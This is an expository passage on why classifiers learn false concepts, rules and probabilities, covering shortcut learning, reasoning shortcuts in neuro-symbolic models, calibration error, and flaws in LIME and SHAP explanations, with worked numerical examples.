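Ignoring imputability barely lowers accuracy on the general test. A network that ignored it but was otherwise perfect would fail on only 16 of the 1,024 cases. In a test where the duty exists in half of the cases, it would score 99.1%, higher than any of the three networks did. The networks also had few examples from which to learn the condition, since a training set of 500 contains on average only about four cases in which imputability alone decides the answer.

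### False structures

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, give a general definition that covers such rules. Let f be the true classification and T the training set. Another classification g, with a different criterion for each class, is a false structure relative to T if

g(x) = f(x) for every x in T, and g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x outside T.

One illustration is someone learning the word for "fire truck" in a foreign language from pictures in which every fire truck comes with a small horizontal blue line. The learner could conclude that the word means "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line". All three meanings fit every picture in the lesson, but they fail under different changes. If the line is tilted, only the first meaning stops fitting. If the line is turned green, the first two do.

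The definition does not measure how bad a false structure is, since a structure counts as false even if it gives only one wrong answer in a billion. Thesing and colleagues suggest measuring this by the probability that f and g disagree. If a tort rule without imputability is learned from data that happened to contain none of the 16 cases where imputability decides the outcome, that probability is 1.6%, assuming all 1,024 cases are equally likely. The error would occur far more often in a court that often heard claims against blameless people.

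In one experiment, Thesing and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical stripes, using 60 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The images with horizontal stripes were darker overall by an amount too small to see. On new images with the same shading, the network was right 100% of the time. When the researchers reversed the shading, so that the images with vertical stripes were darker, it was right 0% of the time, although the images looked the same to a person.

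Thesing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine exactly which rule the network had learned, even in so simple a case. The obvious guess, that it added up the brightness of all the pixels and ignored their arrangement, doesn't quite fit the results. When the researchers made the shading fainter, accuracy fell to 98.5% on the original kind of image and rose to 0.6% on the reversed kind, while a network that simply added up brightness would have stayed at 100% and 0%. Adding up brightness would be a false relation among correct pixel values, though one could equally call overall brightness a false concept that stands in for direction.

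They conjecture that false structures explain both why deep learning succeeds at classification and why tiny changes to an image can alter its answers. They argue that a false structure is usually simpler than the true one, so a network learns it first. A second experiment supports the claim about simplicity. The label depended on one number in a complicated way, but a second number, either 0 or 0.0001, also revealed the label. A network learned to use the second number from only seven examples, and one trained on 5,000 still used it. When the researchers fixed the second number at 0, a network could not learn the true rule from 5,000 examples but could from 10,000.

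The experiments show that networks can learn a simple false rule instead of the true one, but not the much broader conjecture that such rules account for the success of deep learning in general. In both experiments, the researchers gave the training data a cue that perfectly predicted the answer, and their network learned the true rule once they removed that cue from the second task.

### Sentences with the same words

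In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This word-overlap heuristic often works, but it fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", because the second sentence reverses who paid whom.

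They built a test set in which the heuristic was right for half of the pairs and wrong for the rest. The models they tested included BERT, a leading language model at the time, which had scored about 84% on ordinary test pairs. BERT was nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first and usually wrong when it did not. The ordinary training data contained few pairs that contradicted the heuristic, much as the tort data contained few cases that depended on imputability.

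Later work showed that copies of the same model can differ in how much they rely on the heuristic. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details of training. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs was almost identical, between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. The training data was consistent with more than one rule, and how much each copy relied on word order depended on chance.

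In the same year, Min, McCoy and colleagues added training examples in which the subject and object were swapped. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* reports that accuracy on a test of word order rose from 28% to 73%, with no loss on ordinary pairs. As with the welfare benefit, the model could learn more of the true rule when the training data required it. BERT dates from 2018, so these figures don't show how current language models handle word order.

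### When the concepts and the rule are both wrong

The legal networks received correct facts, and the neuro-symbolic models in the previous section received a correct rule, but many models have to learn both the concepts and the rule from labels alone. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* defines a joint reasoning shortcut as a pair of concepts and rule that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true pair. Either or both may be wrong. Even if people have annotated every concept, a model can learn the wrong rule, because when two concepts nearly always occur together, it can use either one.

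Some mismatches are harmless. If the concept extractor outputs 0 for a red light and 1 for no red light, and the rule uses the same reversed coding, the two reversals cancel on every possible input. Such a model is correct under the definition.

In the paper's main example, the errors cancel only on the training data. The model sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The training pairs contain two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. Suppose the extractor reports 0 for any even digit and 1 for any odd digit. The rule then subtracts the second number from the first and answers "odd" if the result is 1.

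| Digits | True sum | Reported concepts | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 12, even | 0, 0 | 0 | Even, correct |
| 7, 3 | 10, even | 1, 1 | 0 | Even, correct |
| 7, 4 | 11, odd | 1, 0 | 1 | Odd, correct |
| 4, 7 | 11, odd | 0, 1 | −1 | Not odd, wrong |

The first three rows show the kinds of pair in the training set, and the model labels all of them correctly. It mislabels every pair of the fourth kind. Its concepts wrongly merge ten digits into two values, and its rule subtracts where it should add.

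With only the digits 0 to 4, the paper counts 64 shortcuts when the developers supply the rule and about 100,000 when the model must learn it.

The researchers then tested whether models learn such shortcuts in practice, this time with every kind of pair in the training data. They scored the models' label and concept predictions by F1. To score a learned rule, they fed it the true concepts and compared its outputs with the correct labels.

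| Model | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rule supplied | 99 | 43 | – |
| Probabilistic logic with a learned rule | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| Concept bottleneck model without concept annotations | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Self-explaining neural network | 99 | 49 | 53 |

A score of about 50 for the rule is close to chance because there are only two possible answers. On images of simple geometric objects sorted into three classes, models that learned their own rule scored 99 for labels, about 20 for concepts and 1 for the rule. When the task was to give the sum itself, which allows no joint shortcuts, the concept bottleneck model scored 98 for labels, 99 for concepts and 100 for the rule. The design can therefore learn both the concepts and the rule when the labels determine them.

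The researchers also trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pair from the worked example. It scored 99 on new pairs of those kinds but 1 on an unfamiliar kind, with an even digit first and an odd digit second. Annotating every digit raised the score on the unfamiliar pairs only to 40. Training the rule on true digits and their labels, without annotations for the extractor, left it at 1. Doing both raised it to 97. Even then, the rule by itself scored only 69 on the unfamiliar pairs, and its score varied widely between runs.

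Less demanding remedies did little. In all the experiments the model processed each digit separately, which had removed the shortcuts in some earlier tests with a fixed rule. The experiments also tested a reconstruction penalty, a penalty for using only a few concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered copies of an image alike. None of these improved the concepts or the rule on the digit task, although contrastive learning stopped the model from merging different digits.

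Developers cannot reliably find the faulty part by replacing one part at a time, because labels improve or get worse depending on how well the two parts fit each other, and neither result shows that one part is sound. In the worked example, replacing the subtraction with the true rule corrects every label, because 0 + 1 is odd and 1 + 1 is even, yet the model still cannot tell a 4 from an 8. Keeping the subtraction and replacing the merged concepts with true digits makes the labels worse. The model used to label the pair 7 and 4 correctly, but their difference is now 3, and the rule no longer gives "odd".

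Scoring the parts separately is difficult too, because concepts learned without annotations have no names. To score the rule, the researchers first had to match each internal unit to the true concept it correlated with best, and when units mix several concepts there is no correct match. Suppose the car whose "red light" unit also covers pedestrians had learned its own rule, to stop whenever that unit is active. The car drives the same way whatever we call the unit, but if we call it "red light", the concept is false and the rule lacks a condition for pedestrians, while if we call it "reason to stop", both are correct.

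## False probabilities: confidence that does not match the facts

A classifier can detect the right concepts, combine them by the right rule and still give its answer the wrong probability. The label is then correct, but people often act on the probability too. A doctor who recommends a risky operation only when a disease is at least 80% likely needs to know whether "ill" means 90% or 69%.

A probability of 0.9 is false if, among all the cases that receive the same label with that probability, the label is right in clearly more or fewer than nine out of ten. A single case cannot show this, because the label is either right or wrong; a patient, for example, is either ill or not.

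### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, use to assess language models:

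ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

The sum covers every bin B, and n is the total number of predictions. For each bin, |B| is the number of predictions, acc(B) is the share that are correct, and conf(B) is the average confidence. The best possible ECE is 0, which means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
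|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 60 | 0.90 | 48 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 0.75 or below | 40 | 0.60 | 30 (75%) | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. Its average confidence and its accuracy over all 100 answers are both 78%, so comparing only those two figures would miss the errors.

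A low ECE does not make predictions useful. If 20% of patients are ill, a program that calls everyone healthy with a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of 0.

### The same test at two clinics

Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Developers build a classifier around the test at a clinic where half of the patients are ill, then install it at a clinic where a fifth are ill. The results for 1,000 patients at each clinic are as follows.

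| | Half are ill | A fifth are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and ill | 450 | 180 |
| Positive but healthy | 50 | 80 |
| **Share of positives who are ill** | **90%** | **69%** |
| Negative and healthy | 450 | 720 |
| Negative but ill | 50 | 20 |
| **Share of negatives who are healthy** | **90%** | **97%** |

At the second clinic the classifier still gives every label a probability of 0.9. "Ill" remains the best label for a positive result, but it is correct for only 180 of the 260 patients who receive it, about 69%, so the doctor with the 80% threshold would operate when she should not. She could not detect the error from the accuracy, which is 90% at both clinics, or from the ECE, which is 0 at both because every answer has a confidence of 0.9 and falls into the same bin. The error appears only when someone checks the two labels separately, because "ill" is right less often than stated and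 "healthy" more often.

The classifier reads the test correctly, and a positive result really is evidence of illness, so neither the concept nor the relation is false. Bayes' rule shows where the error lies:

odds of illness after a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) × odds before the test

The fraction is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 at both clinics. The odds before the test are 1:4 at the new clinic instead of 1:1, so the odds afterwards are 9:4 instead of 9:1, which is a probability of 69%. Developers can make this correction without retraining if they know how common the disease is at the new clinic and the test works equally well there. The test could work less well if the new clinic sees milder cases that the test often misses.

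The best label changes only when fewer than one patient in ten is ill. If 5% of patients are ill, just 32% of those who test positive have the illness.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A probability can match the records exactly and still be wrong for the decision someone wants to make. Caruana and colleagues (2015), whom Ross quotes, describe models that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. One of them, a rule-based system, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

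The risk in the records mixes the outcomes of different kinds of care:

p(death | asthma) = Σ p(death | asthma, care) × p(care | asthma)

Suppose 95% of pneumonia patients with asthma receive intensive care, where 5% die, and the rest receive ordinary care, where 25% die. Their overall death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. If 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, asthma appears to protect people.

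A hospital that wants to know who can safely go without intensive care needs a different quantity, the probability under an intervention:

p(death | asthma, do(ordinary care))

The "do" means that the hospital assigns ordinary care to these patients, instead of observing who received it. In the example this probability is 25%, provided that doctors did not choose the treatment based on how ill each asthma patient was. If they had kept only the mildest cases in ordinary care, the true probability would be higher than 25%. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, the records would contain no data for estimating it.

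Measuring calibration on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem. A model that gives asthma patients a 6% risk is calibrated as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. Its estimate becomes too low when the hospital acts on it and withholds the care that kept their risk down.

The case also looks like a false relation, because the system had correct information about asthma but linked it to lower risk. That link is true if "risk" means the chance of dying under the usual care, but false if it means the danger the illness poses when untreated. Ross favours the second meaning and writes that the outcomes in the data did not represent medical risk. The researchers could see the rule and chose not to use a more accurate neural network trained on such data.

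### Confidence in concepts

A model can also be confident in both its label and its concepts when only its confidence in the label is justified. In the driving example, many ways of mapping true situations to reported ones fit the training labels equally well. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) argue in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* that a model should therefore spread its probability over these mappings.

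Suppose one map reports both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another reports both as "pedestrian". An equal mixture gives each concept a probability of 0.5 whenever either object is present. The car still stops with certainty, since both maps lead to "stop". If both maps identify green lights correctly, the mixture stays confident about those. In general, the mixture has the form

p(c | g) = Σ w(α) × 1[c = α(g)]

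where g is the true state of the concepts, c is the reported state, α is a map that fits the labels, and the weights w(α) add up to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the map turns g into c and 0 otherwise. The benefit appears when someone reuses the concepts. An engineer can program an ambulance to wait whenever "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.5, but no such precaution helps if the extractor gives it 0.

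Standard models tend to learn one map from inputs to concepts. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, using the parity of two bits shown as handwritten digits. The model must decide whether the digits differ, and swapping 0 and 1 never changes the answer. The model solved the task in all 20 of their training runs, but in 11 it learned to read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 with high confidence.

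Most neuro-symbolic models compute a separate probability for each concept and multiply them. Suppose two digits, each 0 or 1, are known to differ, but either could be the 0. The correct probabilities are 0.5 for "0 then 1", 0.5 for "1 then 0" and zero for the other two pairs, but multiplying separate probabilities cannot produce them. If the model gives each digit a 50% chance of being 0, all four pairs get 0.25, which leaves only a 50% chance that the digits differ.

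The driving rule creates a similar problem. If the model treats "red light" and "pedestrian" as independent, with probabilities a and b, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This equals 1 only if a or b equals 1, so the model cannot give "stop" probability 1 without giving at least one of the concepts probability 1.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) questioned whether assuming independence matters in typical applications. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem they used contains no reasoning shortcuts. Van Krieken and colleagues also trained a network with one output for each combination of digits, using a loss that rewarded an even spread over the valid combinations. It got the labels right and gave each of the two possible readings a probability of 0.5. The loss was essential because, in ordinary training, even a network that can represent this uncertainty tends to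 put nearly all the probability on one reading.

### BEARS and later alternatives

BEARS, the method of Marconato and colleagues, trains several concept extractors one after another and averages their outputs. Each new extractor maximises

fit to the labels + γ₁ × difference from the ensemble's average + γ₂ × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly an extractor spreads its probability, and γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms. The aim is a group of models that agree on the labels but disagree on any concept that the labels do not determine. Covering every possible map could require a huge ensemble, but 5 to 10 extractors were enough to improve calibration substantially. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

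In one test, models had to add two digits from 0 to 4, but the training data contained only some of the pairs. DeepProbLog, one of the neuro-symbolic designs described earlier, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 for its labels and 0.69 for its concepts, so checking only the labels would have missed the poor calibration of the concepts. BEARS lowered the concept ECE to 0.37 but raised the label ECE to 0.09. On pairs absent from training, it lowered the concept ECE from 0.87 to 0.38. On real driving scenes, it lowered the ECE for all concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58.

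Lower confidence helps decide which concepts people should annotate. On pictures of coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues asked for annotations of the objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. With standard DeepProbLog, choosing objects this way did no better than choosing them at random, and accuracy levelled off at around 75%.

BEARS makes a model less confident without necessarily making its concepts more accurate. In a later comparison on the digit sums, in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), concept accuracy was 43% both with and without it. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* proposes a single model that starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps. Each step can take account of the concepts already filled in, so the model can represent dependence between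 them. On the digit sums, one version had a concept ECE of 0.05, against 0.37 for BEARS, and raised concept accuracy to 71%. On the driving scenes, another version did slightly worse than BEARS, with 0.19 against 0.16. These driving figures are far below those in the BEARS paper, even for the same method, so figures can only be compared safely within each paper.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, average one trained model's concept probabilities over every relabelling of the concepts that leaves the labels unchanged, so they need neither the ensemble nor the special training. Their test merged the digits 0 to 5 into three labels, one for 0, one for 1 and 2, and one for 3, 4 and 5. On the digits that share a label, the ECE was 0.588 for the original model, 0.102 for BEARS, 0.021 for the diffusion model after ten times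 the usual training, and 0.013 for averaging.

The comparison favours averaging, as Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge, because their method is given the correct set of relabellings and the other two are not. Averaging also has the drawback that it assigns the same even spread over 3, 4 and 5 to a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5, even if the original network could distinguish them. The result is well calibrated, but in this task the concepts contain no more information than the label.

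### Well-calibrated models with unsound reasons

A classifier's confidence in its labels can be calibrated even when it relies on a spurious cue. Suppose the cue-only model from the first section gives every label a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 95 of 100 ordinary images, so its ECE is 0. When the cue has no link to the label, accuracy drops to 50% and the ECE rises to 0.45. When the cue is reversed, the ECE is 0.90.

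Bihani and Rayz tested whether better-calibrated language models rely less on shortcuts. They trained five models on eight text classification tasks and averaged the results over five runs. For each prediction, they used an attribution method to find the three most influential words or word fragments. They counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut if these were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. They conclude that models with lower calibration error tend to rely more on shortcuts.

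The clearest support comes from CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Results on TREC, a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, suggest the opposite.

| Model | CoLA: shortcut-cued | CoLA: ECE | TREC: shortcut-cued | TREC: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 51% | 0.16 | 94% | 0.05 |
| BART | 54% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.02 |
| DeBERTa | 54% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.03 |
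| RoBERTa | 59% | 0.15 | 85% | 0.11 |
| BERT | 67% | 0.11 | 97% | 0.39 |

BERT has the most shortcut-cued predictions on both CoLA and TREC, but its calibration is the best on CoLA and by far the worst on TREC. Ranking the models the same way on the other tasks also gives mixed results, and Bihani and Rayz report no statistical test. Their data therefore do not establish that good calibration generally goes with more shortcuts.

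The measure also counts some good evidence as a shortcut, such as the word "awesome" in a positive review. Words such as "President" can be genuine cues for world news, but models relied on them too heavily. One model classified a report about diplomacy with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news.

*The Reliability Paradox* better supports a narrower claim, that a low ECE does not show that a model's rules are reliable. Over 90% of predictions were shortcut-cued both in sorting news by topic and in detecting hateful posts, yet the ECE was 0.01 for every model on the news task and between 0.36 and 0.48 on the hateful-post task. Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference to how often the shortcuts gave the right label. However, they wrongly claim that ECE does not penalise correct but underconfident predictions. The formula uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, and in the example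 with 100 questions the underconfident bin contributed half of the error. The five models date from 2018 to 2020, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

### Confidence in fragments that people cannot recognise

A classifier can also be highly confident when it receives almost none of an image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, use the term overinterpretation for strong evidence of a class that a model finds in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S that satisfies

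f(x with only S visible) ≥ τ

where f is the network's confidence in its original label and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. The search replaces one pixel at a time with an average value, always choosing the pixel whose loss reduces confidence least.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that this procedure removed last. One network was right on 92.5% of the full images and 92.5% of the fragments, and its average confidence was 0.035 higher on the fragments. Four people were right on 19% of fragments this size, while people are right on about 94% of whole images. The mismatch can also occur with bigger pictures. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a network needed only 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. For "pizza" it used the edge of the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" it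 used the sky.

Networks are often overconfident, so the high figures might have come from poor calibration. To check this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the CIFAR-10 fragments alone. These networks classified about 92% to 95% of new fragments correctly, while networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached only 50% to 54%. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset.

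The random fragments support that conclusion, since guessing would give 10%. The higher figure is less certain evidence, because the original network selected the pixels that best supported its own prediction, and their positions may have revealed that prediction to the new networks. Even if a fragment is sufficient for a prediction, the network may still use the rest of a complete image.

Overinterpretation fits two kinds of false reason, false concepts and false probabilities. A classifier that identifies a traffic light from the sky uses a false concept, because the sky only stands in for the traffic light. Its confidence may match how often traffic lights appear in similar benchmark photographs, but it would be a false probability for a camera on a car, which often records sky with no traffic light.

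Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased both accuracy and the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels, both in training and in use, also increased the number needed. It lowered one network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with blur, noise and other damage.

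## How a false reason becomes a misleading explanation

The usual argument for checking classifiers by their explanations has three premises:

1. The explanation shows what the model used.
2. What it shows is specific enough to reveal a false reason.
3. The reader recognises the reason as false.

If all three premises hold, someone who looks at enough explanations should notice a copyright tag or a missing legal condition before the classifier does harm. Premise 3 depends on people, so only experiments with readers can test it. Researchers can test the first two on models whose data or rules they control, and both fail in some of those tests.

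### Three routes to a false belief

A faithful explanation can mislead a reader who takes it as a fact about the world. For example, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia correctly described what one model had learned from hospital records. A doctor who took the rule as medical fact would withhold care from patients who need it. Here premises 1 and 2 hold, but premise 3 fails.

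An explanation can also hide the false reason. If a classifier relied on the copyright tag but the heatmap marked the horse's head, premise 1 would fail. Other explanations describe part of the classifier's reason accurately but leave out the false part, so premise 2 fails.

The third route to a misleading explanation is giving a real internal feature a false name. Suppose the explanation for a self-driving car's stop is "red light". The unit with that name did cause the stop, but it was responding to a pedestrian. The explanation identifies the right unit but misstates what it responded to, so premise 1 is only half true.

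*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) separates failures of the system from failures that arise when users draw inferences from an explanation. It divides system failures into misleading and contradictory explanations. An explanation is misleading in this sense if the prediction is inaccurate or the explanation is unfaithful. It is contradictory if its parts conflict, if similar cases receive different explanations, or if two methods explain the same case in conflicting ways.

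| Route | Example | Premise that fails | Place in the typology of Bove and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report of an unsound model | "Asthma lowers the risk" | 3 | Not misleading if the prediction is accurate; at most a user's failure |
| Report that hides the false reason | Heatmap on the horse's head | 1 or 2 | Misleading if unfaithful |
| False name | "Red light" for a pedestrian | 1, in part | Misleading if the name counts as part of the explanation |

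The largest difference concerns the first route. When the older classifier labelled a tagged picture "horse", the prediction was accurate and the heatmap was faithful, so the explanation was not misleading by their definition. Someone could still conclude from it that copyright tags are evidence of horses.

Bove and colleagues also treat methods with an exact formula, such as gradient-based heatmaps, as faithful by design. This is true in the narrow sense that the computer calculates what the formula specifies. Whether readers can learn what they want to know about the model from the result depends on the formula.

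### How LIME, SHAP and heatmaps work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by hiding parts of a picture, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the model's outputs f by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many features

The sum is over the altered copies z, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They describe the model only near that input, and only as well as a linear formula can.

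SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide a payoff fairly among the players of a game. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all the others vary. With n features in total, feature i receives the score

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

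where the sum covers every set S that leaves i out. The same number results from revealing the features one by one in a random order and averaging how far the expected output moves when feature i appears. All the scores together add up to the model's output minus its average output. An exact calculation must consider every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature, so the SHAP software usually estimates the scores.

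Heatmaps apply the same idea to pixels. Many use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the image x with a baseline image b, often plain black, and gives pixel i the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average gradient for pixel i on the way from b to x

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the heatmap of the copyright tag, starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's score among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed.

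### The right features under the wrong rule

All these methods produce one number per feature, which limits what they can show about a rule. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied LIME and SHAP to networks trained on the invented welfare benefit for pensioners, where only 12 of the 64 facts matter. Targeted tests had already shown that the networks trained on the original kind of data had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

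The first applicant examined was an 84-year-old woman who met all six conditions. A network trained on 50,000 cases correctly classified her as eligible. LIME and SHAP both gave most of the relevant facts large scores. Only the one yearly contribution she had not paid counted noticeably against her. Her sex scored low, which is right because she was well above the pension age for both men and women. The type of patient and the distance to the hospital also scored low, although her eligibility depended on them.

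Steging and colleagues then averaged the SHAP scores over 500 applicants. For the network trained on only 2,400 cases, the fault showed in the averages. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 highest-scoring facts, and distance scored about as low as the irrelevant facts. SHAP also succeeded in separating most of the relevant facts from the 52 irrelevant ones.

For the network trained on 50,000 cases, the SHAP averages looked almost exactly as they should. Patient type and distance now had high scores, the irrelevant facts had low ones, and the low score for sex was defensible because sex decides the outcome only for people between 60 and 65. Yet the targeted tests had shown that this network often failed when age or distance alone decided the answer. It apparently used distance and patient type but combined them wrongly. Steging and colleagues conclude that nobody could have learned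 from the SHAP and LIME results alone that the network's rule was unsound. They examined only 120 individual LIME explanations, ten for each combination of network and training data, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP averages.

The distance condition shows why a list of features cannot express a rule. Simplify the type of patient and the distance to two options each, and compare the true rule with its exact opposite:

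| Patient | Hospital | True rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient | Near | Eligible | Not eligible |
| In-patient | Far | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Out-patient | Near | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Out-patient | Far | Eligible | Not eligible |

Under either rule, knowing one fact leaves the chance of eligibility at 1/2, and knowing both determines whether the applicant is eligible. The first fact revealed therefore moves the expected output by 0, and the second moves it by 1/2. Averaged over the two orders, each fact's score has a magnitude of 1/4 in every row and under both rules. A chart of average magnitudes would therefore look the same for two networks that disagree about every applicant.

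SHAP does better here than the technique Bench-Capon tried in 1993, which ran a trained network backwards from the output to see which inputs went with "eligible". That technique gives both facts a neutral value, as if neither mattered. SHAP correctly shows that both matter, but not how they combine. A network that makes no use of a condition should be easier to detect, because the facts behind that condition would score close to zero. Some of the tort-law networks made almost no use of imputability.

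### A high score for a feature that changes nothing

The legal study assumed that a feature with a high Shapley value matters to the prediction. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) dispute this with a classifier that has four on-or-off features, A, B, C and D. It outputs 1 if A is off and exactly one of B, C and D is on, and 0 otherwise.

When all four features are off, the output is 0 because none of B, C and D is on. Switching on any one of those three would change the output to 1, but switching on A would not change it. The formula gives A a nonzero score, although one would expect 0. The table groups the calculation by how many of the other features are already known to be off.

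| Already known | Number of sets | Average output before A is known | Average output after | Weight of each set | Contribution to A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/64 |
| One of B, C, D | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 4/64 |
| Two of B, C, D | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 4/64 |
| B, C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The total is 11/64, or about 0.172. The same calculation gives B, C and D a score of about −0.120 each. Anyone who ranks features by the size of their scores, as SHAP users commonly do, will put A first.

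Only the last row describes the actual case, and A contributes nothing in that row. The other rows average over cases in which B, C or D might be on. A being off matters in those cases, because the output can be 1 only when A is off. The score is a correct average over these possibilities, but it is misleading as an explanation of why this case received a 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every possible classifier with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these 65,534 classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. The share of cases affected, calculated from their data, is much lower, at about 10%, because a classifier is counted even if only one of its 16 cases is affected. An irrelevant feature outranked every other feature, as A does, in 1.9% of classifiers and 0.16% of cases. These figures do not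 predict how often the problem arises in practice, because trained classifiers are not a random sample of all possible classifiers.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use an even smaller model, which predicts a number from two features. If the first feature is 1, the prediction is always 1. If the first feature is 0, the prediction is 3/2 when the second feature is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. Suppose that both features are 1. The first feature alone guarantees the prediction, but its score is

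½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 0

The second feature scores 1/4, even though it doesn't affect the prediction when the first is 1. The first feature scores 0 because its two terms cancel. Learning its value raises the expected prediction if nothing else is known and lowers it by the same amount if the second feature is known. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same fault, so it is not limited to yes-or-no features.

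### Replies to the counterexamples

A defender of SHAP can say that its scores measure a different kind of importance from the relevance that Marques-Silva and Huang define, and that "important" need not mean "relevant" in their sense. In the four-feature example, the scores add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 3/16. Marques-Silva and Huang count a feature as relevant only if it belongs to some irreducible set of features whose values guarantee the output, and the only such set here is B, C and D.

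Whether a score misleads people depends largely on what they have been led to expect. According to an early proposal for using Shapley values, quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang, a feature with no influence on the prediction scores 0. This holds for A if "influence" includes any effect on the average output while other features are unknown, because A has such an effect, but not if it means that changing the feature would help to change the answer in this case. Someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know why will probably assume the second meaning.

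*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows that the counterexamples still hold under a stricter definition of relevance that a critic might prefer, which uses only the sets with the fewest features instead of all irreducible sets. Any feature that is irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under the stricter one. This does not settle whether SHAP should measure relevance at all.

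Létoffé and colleagues quote other defenders, who acknowledge the criticism but still use SHAP because of its "demonstrated effectiveness" and note that the original SHAP paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

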